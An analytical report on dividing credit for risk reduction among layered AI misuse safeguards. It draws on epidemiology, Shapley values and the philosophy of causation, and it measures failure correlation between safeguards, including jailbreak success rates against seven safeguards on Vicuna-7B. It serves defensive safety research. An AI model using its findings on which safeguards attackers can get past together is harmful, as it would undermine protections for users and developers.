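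Logarithms also make it harder to combine different harms. If a safeguard halves a biological risk of 100 and doubles a cyber risk of 1, its logarithmic credits for the two sum to zero, although the total risk falls from 101 to 52.

A logarithmic scale can't divide credit sensibly when the residual risk is zero, because zero has no logarithm. This happened in OpenAI's universal jailbreak test, where the attacker's success rate fell from 83.0% to 10.0% with the early safeguards and to 0% after further work. Measured in percentage points, the early safeguards get credit for 73 and the further work for 10, but on a logarithmic scale the further work gets infinite credit.

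An analyst could reasonably replace the zero with a small number, because no finite test proves that a risk is exactly zero. But the logarithmic shares then depend heavily on the number chosen. The further work gets 52% of the logarithmic credit if the true rate is 1%, and 69% if it is 0.1%. If credit is measured in percentage points instead, the same change raises its share only from 11% to 12%.

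The result for the three-layer example also depends on the layers failing independently. In the redundant stack, where classifiers catch everything that training catches, training divides the risk by 2.5 if it comes before the classifiers and leaves it unchanged if it comes after them. The order matters again, so the analyst still has to choose a rule for dividing credit. A Shapley average of the logarithms gives training 20%, classifiers 50% and access controls 30%. Training and access controls tied at 25 out of 90 in units of harm, so the change of scale breaks the tie. Real layers often miss the same inputs (a later section measures this overlap), so logarithms are unlikely to remove the interaction.

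### Additive and multiplicative interaction in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long argued about which scale to use. According to Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), epidemiologists commonly looked for departures from a multiplicative model, in which each risk factor multiplies the risk by a fixed amount. This may be partly because case-control studies were common and partly because some researchers believed multiplication reflected the underlying biology. Recent work favours the additive scale, in part because it shows where a programme could prevent the most disease.

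The same data can look very different on the two scales. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer risk in smokers and people who had worked with asbestos. Compared with people who had neither exposure, those who only smoked had 21.7 times the risk, those exposed only to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and those with both exposures had 43.1 times the risk. The combined figure would have been about 221 if the two effects multiplied, and 30.9 if the extra risks added. The observed figure was significantly below the first prediction and slightly, but not significantly, above the second. The effects therefore partly overlap on a multiplicative scale but may not interact at all on an additive one.

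The study was meant to find out whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale was the right one for that question. Smoking seemed to add about the same absolute risk whether or not people had been exposed, so the data gave no reason for a special programme. A developer deciding where to spend money on safeguards has a similar question, because it wants to know how many harmful events each option would prevent.

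Multiplication can also be justified. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, considers it appropriate when a cause acts in stages, with early factors creating a vulnerable group on which later factors act. Filters that an attack has to pass in sequence resemble this. But *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guide, warns that a good fit to either model doesn't prove how the causes work. It points to a layout that shows the separate and joint effects, so that readers can check for either kind of interaction. A table of residual risks does this for safeguards.

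Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects additive. They caution against changing to a scale that is hard to understand just to get simpler results. Taking the cube root of a risk might remove an interaction, for example, but few people could interpret an effect on that scale.

Changing the scale cannot remove an interaction if an effect changes direction. In one study, a type of hormone therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women. Similarly, the warning message from the last section lowered the risk from 100 to 90 on its own but raised it from 20 to 30 when added to a classifier. On any scale that keeps larger risks above smaller ones, the message will still lower risk in the first configuration and raise it in the second.

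The choice of scale also matters when researchers combine attributable fractions. In *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022) report fractions for the European Union in 2019 that add up to 269% for heart disease and 125% for lung cancer across risk factors. As *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains, a case caused by smoking, inactivity and poor diet together counts under all three. First-in figures for safeguards have the same problem, because they can credit several safeguards with the same risk reduction.

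Plass and colleagues describe a common correction, which multiplies the shares that would remain:

combined fraction = 1 − (1 − first fraction) × (1 − second fraction) × …

For the three safeguards, this correctly gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 96%. For lung cancer it gives about 85%, and for heart disease about 97%. The formula prevents totals above 100%, but it assumes the risk factors are independent. Plass and colleagues note that smoking and drinking occur together almost twice as often as independence would imply. The formula also needs adjusting when one risk factor acts through another, and it doesn't show how to divide the combined figure.

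### Dividing an increase in cyber risk

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, attributes changes in risk on a logarithmic scale in its December 2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The report models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model, the expected annual loss is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The researchers estimated each factor for attackers with and without help from AI, then used Shapley values to divide the change in risk among the four.

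The report uses logarithms because Shapley values add up, whereas the factors in its models multiply. Each factor's Shapley value is then the logarithm of the amount by which AI multiplies that factor. According to the report, without logarithms, a necessary factor would also get too little credit, because its effect would be split with other factors.

To compare the nine models, the researchers divided each factor's value by the sum of the absolute values of all four. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, multiplies the attempts per attacker by 1.25 and the success rate by 1.6, and lowers the damage per attack by a fifth. Total risk rises by a factor of 3.2. The normalised scores are about 43% for attackers, 14% for attempts, 29% for success and −14% for damage.

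These scores add up to 100% only if the minus sign is ignored. With the sign they add up to 72%, so they are not shares of the increase in risk. They also don't show how large the increase is, because a scenario in which AI barely changes the risk can have the same scores as one in which it multiplies the risk tenfold. The normalisation is useful for comparing patterns across models but not for working out how much harm each factor adds.

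No factor dominated across the nine models. A factor that accounted for much of the increase in one scenario could be unimportant in another or even lower the risk, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. Much of this variation may come from the estimates. Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, so the researchers used a language model to simulate several security experts for the rest. They attribute some of the negative scores to the language model's tendency to give overly narrow ranges, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

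SaferAI divided an increase in risk among its causes, while a developer wants to divide a reduction among safeguards. When risk is measured in units of harm, this affects whether the combined effect is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Two factors that each double a risk of 100 raise it by 100 alone and by 300 together, which is more than the sum of 200. Two safeguards that each halve the risk remove 50 alone and 75 together, which is less than the sum of 100. On a logarithmic scale, neither pair has an interaction, because each factor or safeguard changes the logarithm of the risk by the same amount whether or not the other is present.

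SaferAI built its models so that the four factors multiply, which guaranteed that the logarithmic division would have no interaction term. Developers don't build real safeguard stacks to follow such a formula, so a developer would have to test whether the effects of its layers multiply before using the same method.

### "More than the sum of its parts"

In its July report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI called the safeguards "a safety stack that is more than the sum of its parts". The report lists the parts as the models' safety training, activation classifiers, conversation scanning with real-time blocking, and automated systems that look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI probably meant the phrase loosely, but it can be read as a claim about interaction, and what would make that claim true depends on the scale used to measure risk.

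In units of harm, the claim holds only if the stack removes more risk than the sum of its four parts' first-in figures. This is impossible if those figures total at least 100% of the original risk. Some of the parts look too strong on their own for the claim to hold generally. On OpenAI's biology tests, safety training alone scored 94.3% and the two-tier monitor scored 94.8%. The test sets differ, but if both layers stopped about that share of the same attempts, their figures would total roughly 189%.

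On the logarithmic scale, the stack would have to divide the risk by more than the product of its layers' separate reduction factors. With the same two figures, independent layers would let through 5.7% × 5.2%, or about 0.3% of attempts, and the claim would be true if the pair let through less. A stack can pass this test while failing the additive one. If each of two layers used alone cuts the risk from 100 units to 50, and the pair cuts it to 10, the pair removes 90 units, which is less than the sum of the separate reductions (100). But it divides the risk by ten, which is more than the product of the separate factors (four).

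OpenAI tries to make its biology safeguards fail independently, but independence alone would not make the stack more than the sum of its parts on either scale. If the layers failed independently, their combined risk reduction would equal the sum of their individual reductions on a logarithmic scale and be less than that sum in units of harm. To exceed the sum, the layers would have to catch each other's misses more often than they would by chance, or make each other more effective. The second is plausible for parts of this stack, such as monitors whose flags can lead to bans.

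Testing the claim would take at least six configurations: no safeguards, each of the four parts alone, and the full stack. OpenAI would have to run them all against the same attacks, with enough repeated attempts for bans and cross-conversation monitoring to have an effect. The six results would show whether the claim holds on each scale. Finding out which parts were responsible for any surplus could take all 16 combinations of the four parts.

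The report does not contain these six results. It gives scores for the models without the other safeguards and the monitor's detection rates on a separate set of examples. For the universal jailbreak, it compares a safety-trained model with and without blocking, which shows how much blocking added to safety training against one attack. The comparison does not include blocking on a model without safety training, and the report gives no figure for how much risk the cross-conversation systems remove on their own.

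## Whether a joint effect has parts at all

If OpenAI tested all 16 combinations of layers and published the results, readers would know the risk in every configuration but would still have to decide how much each layer contributed to the reduction. Some philosophers and scientists think that certain joint effects have no true division of this kind, because no part of the effect belongs to one cause rather than another. Others think each cause's contribution is real and measurable, and still others think a fair convention is good enough.

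### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the biologist Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) compared two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense. Lewontin argued that, for the same reason, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment. When causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to the causes of an individual event.

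Geneticists often ask instead how much of the variation in height within a population is associated with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. The answer depends on which genes and environments are present in the population. In a field of genetically identical plants, genes account for none of the variation in height, although no plant could grow without them.

A company that compares its own products can run into the same problem. If all the products have the same classifiers but only some have access controls, the classifiers explain none of the difference in risk between products, even if they stop most attempts in every one.

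Lewontin thought geneticists should instead study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that each combination of genes and environment produces. The equivalent for safeguards is the table of residual risks. It already shows what happens when someone changes a layer, so on this view dividing credit adds nothing true to it.

### Forces and heights

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, a reprint of a 1988 paper), the philosopher Sober asked why physicists can divide a particle's acceleration between gravity and electricity when nobody can divide a person's height between genes and environment. Separate laws give the gravitational force from the masses and the electrical force from the charges. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 units and electricity alone by 2 in the same direction, together they accelerate it by 5, and gravity's part is 3.

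The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill used the term "composition of causes" for cases where the joint effect is the sum of the effects that the causes would have had separately. Height is not such a case. Genes without an environment produce no person, so there is no separate amount of height to add.

The division of the acceleration is also what Sober calls local, meaning it depends on the forces acting on that particle and not on what other particles are doing. An analysis of variance isn't local, because what it attributes to genes can change when the rest of the population changes.

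Sober distinguished how much a cause contributed from whether it made a difference. For the particle, both questions lead to the same number, since without gravity the acceleration would fall by 3. For height, only the second question can be answered. A better diet might have made someone two inches taller, but it doesn't follow that two inches of their height came from diet and the rest from genes.

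For safeguards, the test is whether the risk two layers remove together equals the sum of what each would remove alone. The first pair in this table is a new invented example, and the other two come from earlier sections.

| Pair of layers | Removed alone | Removed together | Due to one layer only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter and cybersecurity filter | 30 and 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
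| Training and classifiers, failing independently | 60 and 80 | 92 | 44 | 48 |
| Classifiers and account bans | 60 and 0 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Only the two specialised filters pass. They resemble the two bricklayers because each handles requests that the other doesn't. Classifiers and bans resemble the bricklayer and the mortar mixer for the 30 units that need both. Those units are their joint dividend, which can't be credited to either layer alone.

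Training and classifiers fail for a different reason, since either alone could have stopped the 48 shared attempts. If the model refuses a request before a classifier reads the answer, the logs will record that training stopped it. This is a local fact, like which man laid a particular brick. But if that man had gone home, the other might have laid it. Counting the bricks each man laid therefore measures the work he did, but not necessarily the difference he made.

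### When either layer would have stopped the attack

Suppose the model would refuse a request and a classifier that reads prompts would also block it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Each layer's leave-one-out figure for such an attack is zero, as it was for the duplicate classifiers. Of the 96 attempts that the independent three-layer stack removes, 70 are overdetermined.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in 2004. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains it with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the result would have changed if any of them had voted the other way. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. In general,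 the degree is

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause.

If two layers would each stop an attack alone, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and if three would, each has 1/3. Adding up these degrees over all the stopped attempts in the independent stack gives 29 for training, 44 for classifiers and 23 for access controls, which are their Shapley values. But the 30 attempts that only classifiers and bans together can stop depend directly on both layers, so each layer has a degree of 1 for each attempt. The totals for that stack are 90 for classifiers and 30 for bans, which are the leave-one-out figures and add up to more than the stack removes. Halpern's measure allows this, as in the 6–5 election, where the six supporters' degrees add up to 6.

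Halpern separates responsibility from blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what people know or should know. In a firing squad of ten, only one marksman has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A team that doesn't know which attacks will come could calculate expected credit in the same way. Training in the independent stack would get an expected credit of 0.29 per attempt.

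The philosopher Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, his doctoral thesis, defends another measure. It starts from the difference between causing part of an effect and contributing to the causing of the whole. When two people link hands around a tree, they surround it together. The one with longer arms contributes more, because that person comes closer to surrounding the tree alone. In the same way, Kaiserman compares how likely the effect would be given each of the causes that jointly produced it:

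share of cause i = P(effect given i) / Σⱼ P(effect given j).

In one of his examples, a committee passes a harmful motion. One member has two votes, three others have one each, and all four vote in favour. The motion would still have passed without any one member's support, so nobody's vote made a difference. Yet the member with two votes seems to have contributed more than the others. In any pair whose three votes were enough to pass the motion, the formula gives that member 58% of the credit and the colleague 42%, assuming each member was equally likely to vote either way. The example is a good reason to think that contributing can be more than making a difference.

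Oddly, the formula makes each safeguard's credit for stopping an attack depend on how often the safeguards work in general. Take an attack that only classifiers and bans together can stop, and suppose classifiers work 90% of the time and bans 50%, independently. The chance of stopping the attack is 50% given that classifiers are working and 90% given that bans are working, so classifiers get 36% of the credit and bans 64%. If bans also worked 90% of the time, the split would be even, although the attack and how the layers stopped it would be the same. The division therefore isn't local in Sober's sense. Kaiserman accepts that contributions depend on context, meaning the facts that people hold fixed when they discuss a cause, but a company would then have to choose a context before it could report a share.

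The measures also disagree about the two simplest attacks.

| Measure | Either layer was enough | Both layers were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Kaiserman's contribution | 1 and 1 | Shares that add up to 1 |

Kaiserman's measure gives both layers a full 1 in the first column if each counts as having caused the stop on its own.

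### The case against degrees of causation

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, think such disagreements are a reason to give up on degrees of causation. They imagine that one author had the guiding idea, another put in the most hours on tasks anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. If asked who contributed most, they would ask, "Most of what?" Ideas, hours and words are all real quantities. Someone who cares about one of them can use it directly, and calling it the degree of causation adds no information.

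They make the same point about blame. If one person polluted a lake heavily and another added a single drop of waste, we can blame the first person more for causing more pollution, without saying they were more of a cause. A developer can likewise report how many attempts a layer blocked, or how many more would succeed without it.

Baron and colleagues argue that combining the quantities into one overall ranking doesn't help either. They rely on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can at once handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous agreement, compare two options without regard to a third, and avoid letting one ranking always decide. In the redundant stack, for example, training ranks second by first-in figures but last by leave-one-out figures, so an overall ranking has to favour one of them.

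The theorem is less of a problem for dividing credit among safeguards than among authors, because it covers methods that use only the order of the options. Incremental credits are amounts of harm in a common unit, so an analyst can average them, as the Shapley value does. The analyst still has to choose the weights, because the full table of risks doesn't determine them.

Baron and colleagues limit their argument to particular events. They find it plausible that smoking could be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in a whole population. Residual risk is also an average over many attempts, so it could be sensible to claim that classifiers generally prevent more harm than access controls, though the claim may hold only in some configurations.

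### Shares from counterfactual probabilities

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a statistical method for deriving shares of responsibility from what would have happened if the exposures had been different. Its example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the Norwegian data it uses, the lung cancer rate was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both.

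They sort such workers into five types. Some would have developed cancer only from smoking, some only from asbestos, some from either, some only from the combination, and some anyway. Nobody can observe a particular worker's type, so the method averages over the types, weighted by their probabilities. It also needs a rule for each type. The simplest rule gives all the responsibility to a cause that acted alone, half to each if either was enough or both were needed, and none to either if the cancer would have occurred anyway. If r is the cancer rate under the exposures named, smoking's share is then

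[r(both) + r(smoking) − r(asbestos) − r(neither)] / [2 × r(both)].

This comes to 51.8% for smoking, 45.6% for asbestos, and the remaining 2.7% for the worker's background risk. The formula is the Shapley value for two factors, divided by the total risk. For training and classifiers alone, it gives the same 36 and 56 units out of 92 as before.

Two assumptions carry over to safeguards. The first is no confounding, which in a test of safeguards means that every configuration faces comparable attempts. The second is that effects are monotonic. In the cancer example, this means that neither exposure ever protects anyone, and for safeguards it means that adding a layer never helps an attack succeed. The warning message that showed attackers what triggers a block would violate this assumption. Luo and colleagues also assume that neither factor affects whether the other is present.

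Even under these assumptions, the rates don't determine how many cases belong to each type. Suppose tests show only that training alone stops 60 attempts, classifiers alone stop 80, and the two together stop 92. Perhaps either layer could stop 48 of these attempts and none needs both. But the results would be the same if either layer could stop 60 and another 12 needed both.

Under equal splitting, training gets 36 in both cases, because the unknown number cancels out. Luo and colleagues prove that the shares are identifiable, meaning that the rates determine them exactly, whenever the splitting rule is balanced. A rule is balanced if a factor's share when either factor is enough, plus its share when both are needed, equals its share when only the first factor matters plus its share when only the second does. If a company gives training all the credit for attempts that either layer could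 stop but splits the credit equally when both are needed, the rule isn't balanced, and training's share could be anything from 60 to 66 units.

The choice of rule can matter far more than this uncertainty. With the same cancer rates, a rule that puts more responsibility on the workplace gives asbestos a share of 56.2% to 57.4%, while one that puts more on smoking gives it 35.2% to 36.5%. The data can help estimate how often each kind of joint effect might occur, but they don't determine how to split it. Luo and colleagues leave that choice to experts in law or other relevant fields.

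### Parfit on shares of the total

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) rejected what he called the share-of-the-total view, which credits each person in a joint effort with a fraction of the result. Philosophy Now describes two of his rescue-mission examples, with numbers.

In one rescue mission, four people can save a hundred lives if all of them take part, but one of them could instead save fifty lives alone. That person's share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, which makes leaving look better, although only fifty people would then be saved instead of a hundred. In the other mission, five people share the credit for saving a hundred lives, but four would be enough. The fifth person's share is 20 lives, but that person adds nothing and would do more good by saving ten people elsewhere.

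In an earlier section, Shapley values led to the same two errors: they undervalued account bans, which the stack needs, and overvalued training that the classifiers had made redundant. Parfit's remedy was to compare what happens if someone acts with what happens if they don't.

That comparison doesn't work well for overdetermined harm. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, neither shot alone changes whether the victim dies. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference alone. Applied to layers, this means measuring the effect of the group. Removing both training and classifiers from the independent stack raises the risk by 46 units, from 4 to 50, while their leave-one-out figures add up to only 22. The other 24 units are attempts that either layer could stop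 but access controls could not. Credit for them goes to the pair, and the proposal doesn't require dividing it.

Parfit (1988) withdrew this proposal in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*. He wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. For safeguards, much depends on who decides. A board that controls both layers can compare keeping both with dropping both, which is an ordinary choice between two options. If separate teams each control one layer, each may find that neglecting its own layer alone makes no difference, even though the stack fails if both teams neglect theirs.

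### Shares as a convention

Defenders of the Shapley value can accept all this and still use it as a fair way to assign credit or blame. In one example from *Shapley values*, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. The damage would have happened without any one of them, so each person's leave-one-out figure is zero. Under the Shapley value, each is responsible for a tenth of the damage. Likewise, if the two teams with redundant safeguards both neglected them, each team could be held responsible for half of the harm.

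The essay also uses the value to discourage people from competing for credit. Suppose Alice and Bob can fund a project that needs them both. Alice waits until Bob has paid, then claims the whole benefit because nothing would have happened without her money. Averaging her contribution over both orders gives her half the credit, whether she pays first or last.

Sempere later described the Shapley value more cautiously. *Shapley values II* (2020) outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing value, similar to Arrow's, and concludes that every solution is unsatisfactory in some way, so people have to choose which tradeoffs to accept. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperation. The axioms don't support that claim, because someone can dispute them without making a mathematical error.

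Other writers see no need for credit to add up. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* describes a debate in which two of three judges vote for the winner. The winner and both of those judges are each counterfactually responsible for the victory, so their credits add up to three victories when only one occurred. These credits are consistent because each comes from a separate comparison with what would have happened without that person. Double counting occurs only when someone treats the sum as the total benefit.

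When other people's choices are already settled, the two sides agree more than they seem to. In the earlier example of two donors, suppose Bob has irrevocably paid for his half of the joint project. Alice can then add 15 units there or 10 elsewhere. If she used her original Shapley value of 7.5 for the joint project, she would make the worse choice. A defender of Shapley values can reply that Bob's payment is now fixed and only Alice is still a player. Her Shapley value is then 15, the same as her leave-one-out figure.

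### Where the positions part

Whether "contribution" means more than making a difference depends partly on the kind of joint effect. When layers overlap and act in sequence, the logs can record which one blocked an attempt, even if another would have blocked it otherwise. When two layers are both necessary, no such record separates their parts. Every proposed division of the 30 units between classifiers and bans fits the same risks in all four configurations, so choosing one division over another can't improve predictions about them. Kaiserman would still want a measure of contribution to decide how much compensation a wrongdoer owes. Baron and colleagues would base that decision directly on something else, such as how negligent each person was. A company could likewise reward its teams for effort or skill without claiming to have measured their causal shares.

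The other disagreement is whether a conventional share should guide decisions. If only one team can change its plans, the option with the highest leave-one-out figure is also best for the whole stack. When several teams can change their plans, following those figures may keep them in a poor arrangement, as it did the two donors who both stayed with the joint project. Shapley values got the donors out of that arrangement but can lead a single team to a worse choice. Suppose the team behind the account bans could instead build an unrelated filter that removes 20 units. If the company paid teams by Shapley value, the team would switch, because its share would rise from 15 to 20. The stack would lose the 30 units that bans add and gain only 20 from the filter.

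## How much real safeguards overlap

Every way of dividing credit starts from the risk in each configuration. For two layers, that risk depends on how often they miss the same attempts as well as on how often each one misses. If both layers examine the same attempts and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them, the share that gets past both is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

Phi is the failure correlation between two layers. For each layer, an analyst marks every attempt 1 if the layer missed it and 0 if the layer caught it, then correlates the two lists. Phi is 0 if the layers fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same attempts, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

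In the three-layer example, training misses 40% of attempts and classifiers miss 20%, so the square root is about 0.196. If the two fail independently, both miss 8% of attempts. With a phi of 0.4, both miss 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.196, or about 15.8%. Phi can't exceed about 0.61 here, because the attempts that both miss can't be more than the 20% that classifiers miss. At that value, training catches none of the attempts that classifiers miss, as in the redundant stack.

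| Phi | Missed by both | Training's credit after classifiers | Training's leave-one-out figure | Training's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.41 (lowest possible) | 0% | 20 | 10 | 31.7 |
| 0 | 8% | 12 | 6 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 15.8% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| 0.61 (highest possible) | 20% | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The last two columns assume that access controls fail independently of the other layers. The leave-one-out figure depends heavily on phi, while the Shapley value changes much less, mainly because a third of its weight is on the effect of training alone. A developer that tested each layer separately would know the 40% and the 20%, but not which row of the table applied.

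### The independence assumption in engineering

Software engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output most of them agreed on. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea on 27 versions that students at two universities had written from one specification. Across a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

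Separate teams sometimes make the same mistake, but their safeguards can fail together even when they don't. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that this can happen simply because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to stop and half are hard. Training misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, while classifiers miss 5% and 35%. Overall, they still miss 40% and 20%. Even if they fail independently within each half, both miss 12.5% of attacks, rather than the 8% expected if their failures were independent overall. The correlation between their failures (phi) is about 0.23.

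In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that systems built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the classifiers had missed 35% of the attacks that are easy for training to stop and 5% of those that are hard for it to stop, only 3.5% would get past both. This is the best argument for building layers in different ways, but it holds only if the attacks that are hard for one layer to stop are easy for the other.

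Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with hardware, since two backup pumps may fail together because they share a power supply or a careless maintenance crew. They call this common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for it, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures also disables the other. If each pump fails 1% of the time and that fraction is 10%, both fail about 0.11% of the time, about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

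### Papers that multiply bypass rates

Some work on AI safeguards still starts by multiplying the layers' miss rates. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an invented example about prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. The model refuses 60% of direct injections, an input classifier stops 70%, and an output filter stops 50%. Multiplying the miss rates gives 40% × 30% × 50% = 6%.

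They repeat the calculation for each type of attack, which is better than using one miss rate per layer. For example, the input classifier lowers the success rate of injections hidden in retrieved documents only from 80% to 76%, because it has no access to those documents. But the method still assumes that layers fail independently within each type. Darapaneni and colleagues explain why that assumption can be wrong: the same input can get past several layers built from the same family of models, and two filters that can't process a language will both miss attacks written in it.

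*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) multiplies assumed bypass rates for a proposed seven-layer defence of government chatbots. Four of the layers face attacks that escalate over a conversation: a filter that judges the meaning of messages (30%), a system that tracks the conversation's risk (15%), an anomaly detector (20%) and human review (5%). The product of these four rates is 0.045%.

Patil recognises that several of these layers rely on similar judgements about language, and corrects the product with

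corrected rate = (product of all rates)^(1 − ρ) × (rate of the weakest layer)^ρ,

where ρ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete correlation. With ρ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%. The published table instead lists 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2%. The last of these is impossible under Patil's own assumptions, because a stack can't let through more than its best layer does, and human review lets through 5%. The formula has a related flaw. As ρ rises, its result moves towards the weakest layer's 30%, although layers that overlap completely still let through only what the best one misses.

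Another problem is that the 5% rate for human review assumes that reviewers see the conversation. In Patil's design, other layers trigger the review, so reviewers may never see an attack that those layers miss, just as account bans do nothing without a classifier's flags. Without human review, the estimate becomes the product of the other three rates, 0.9%, which is 20 times the original.

Patil also tries to derive an upper bound on the correlation from theory. The bound adds a term for how much information two layers share about the input to an allowance for common causes based on the beta-factor model. The allowance uses a fraction of at most 15%, which Patil takes from the share of listed attack types that don't depend on what a detector looks at. This fraction is not a measured rate of joint failure, and Patil says such measurements are essential.

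A simulation in the same paper suggests why. Four layers together detected 72.9% of 716 harmful scenarios. The filter that judges meaning was the only layer to detect 43.6% of all the scenarios. The corresponding figures for the other three layers were 1.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%. By this leave-one-out measure, most of the stack's protection came from one layer. However, most scenarios were single messages, so the layers that track whole conversations had little to analyze.

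### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this overlap in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training, and repeated much of the work on Llama-2-7b, which refuses far more readily. They used automated attacks that adapted to the safeguard in place, and ran 100 harmful requests three times, for 300 attempts per configuration. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Vicuna under two attack methods.

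| Safeguard | What it does | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and answers with a separate model | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Tries several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for harm in the model's activations | 73% | 21% |
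| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Looks for harm at an earlier stage of processing | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |

The guard model lowers the first attack's success rate by 71 percentage points, and five of the other six safeguards make no clear difference. The guard model lowers the second attack's success rate by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. The refusal-priming prompt, which made no clear difference against the first attack, has the largest effect on the second, lowering its success rate by 15 points.

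The second attack did better than the first against the guard, even though it had only about a thirtieth of the search budget. The smaller budget probably explains why it did worse against everything else, and with a larger one it might also have got past the refusal-priming prompt more often. If a company had used only one of these attacks to divide its safety budget, the team it rewarded would have depended on which attack it used.

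### Three kinds of overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed separately measured three senses in which two safeguards can "fail together". They measured whether attackers can get the same harmful requests past both safeguards when they may write a different prompt for each, whether both safeguards miss the same prompt, and how often attacks succeed against the assembled stack. The identity for the joint miss rate requires the second measure.

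For shared vulnerable requests, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found similar agreement between repeated runs of the attack against Vicuna with no safeguard, so these values alone don't show that very different safeguards have similar weaknesses. Pairs of these control runs had an average phi of 0.620, with three estimates ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this average, by at most 0.026, which is much less than the variation among the control estimates.

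The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair shares a weakness beyond what the requests and the attack have in common. Much of the correlation arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. After the researchers allowed for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average phi for those fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Language models graded most of the answers and sometimes disagreed, but using a human's labels where available did not change this conclusion.

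Safeguards can fail together even without a shared design flaw, because some requests are hard for all of them to catch. This shared difficulty raises the joint miss rate just as much as a shared flaw would. The cause affects which fix to choose, because replacing one safeguard with a differently designed one may not help if attackers can still easily get the same requests through.

When one layer misses very little and another misses a lot, the highest possible phi is low, so the two can overlap heavily and still have a low phi. Pairs that included the guard had a phi of only 0.01 to 0.11, which would otherwise suggest near independence. For the guard and the likelihood filter, with miss rates of 3% and 72%, the highest possible phi is about 0.11, and the measured value was 0.110. Nearly every request that got past the guard must also have got past the filter, so the filter caught almost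 nothing that the guard missed.

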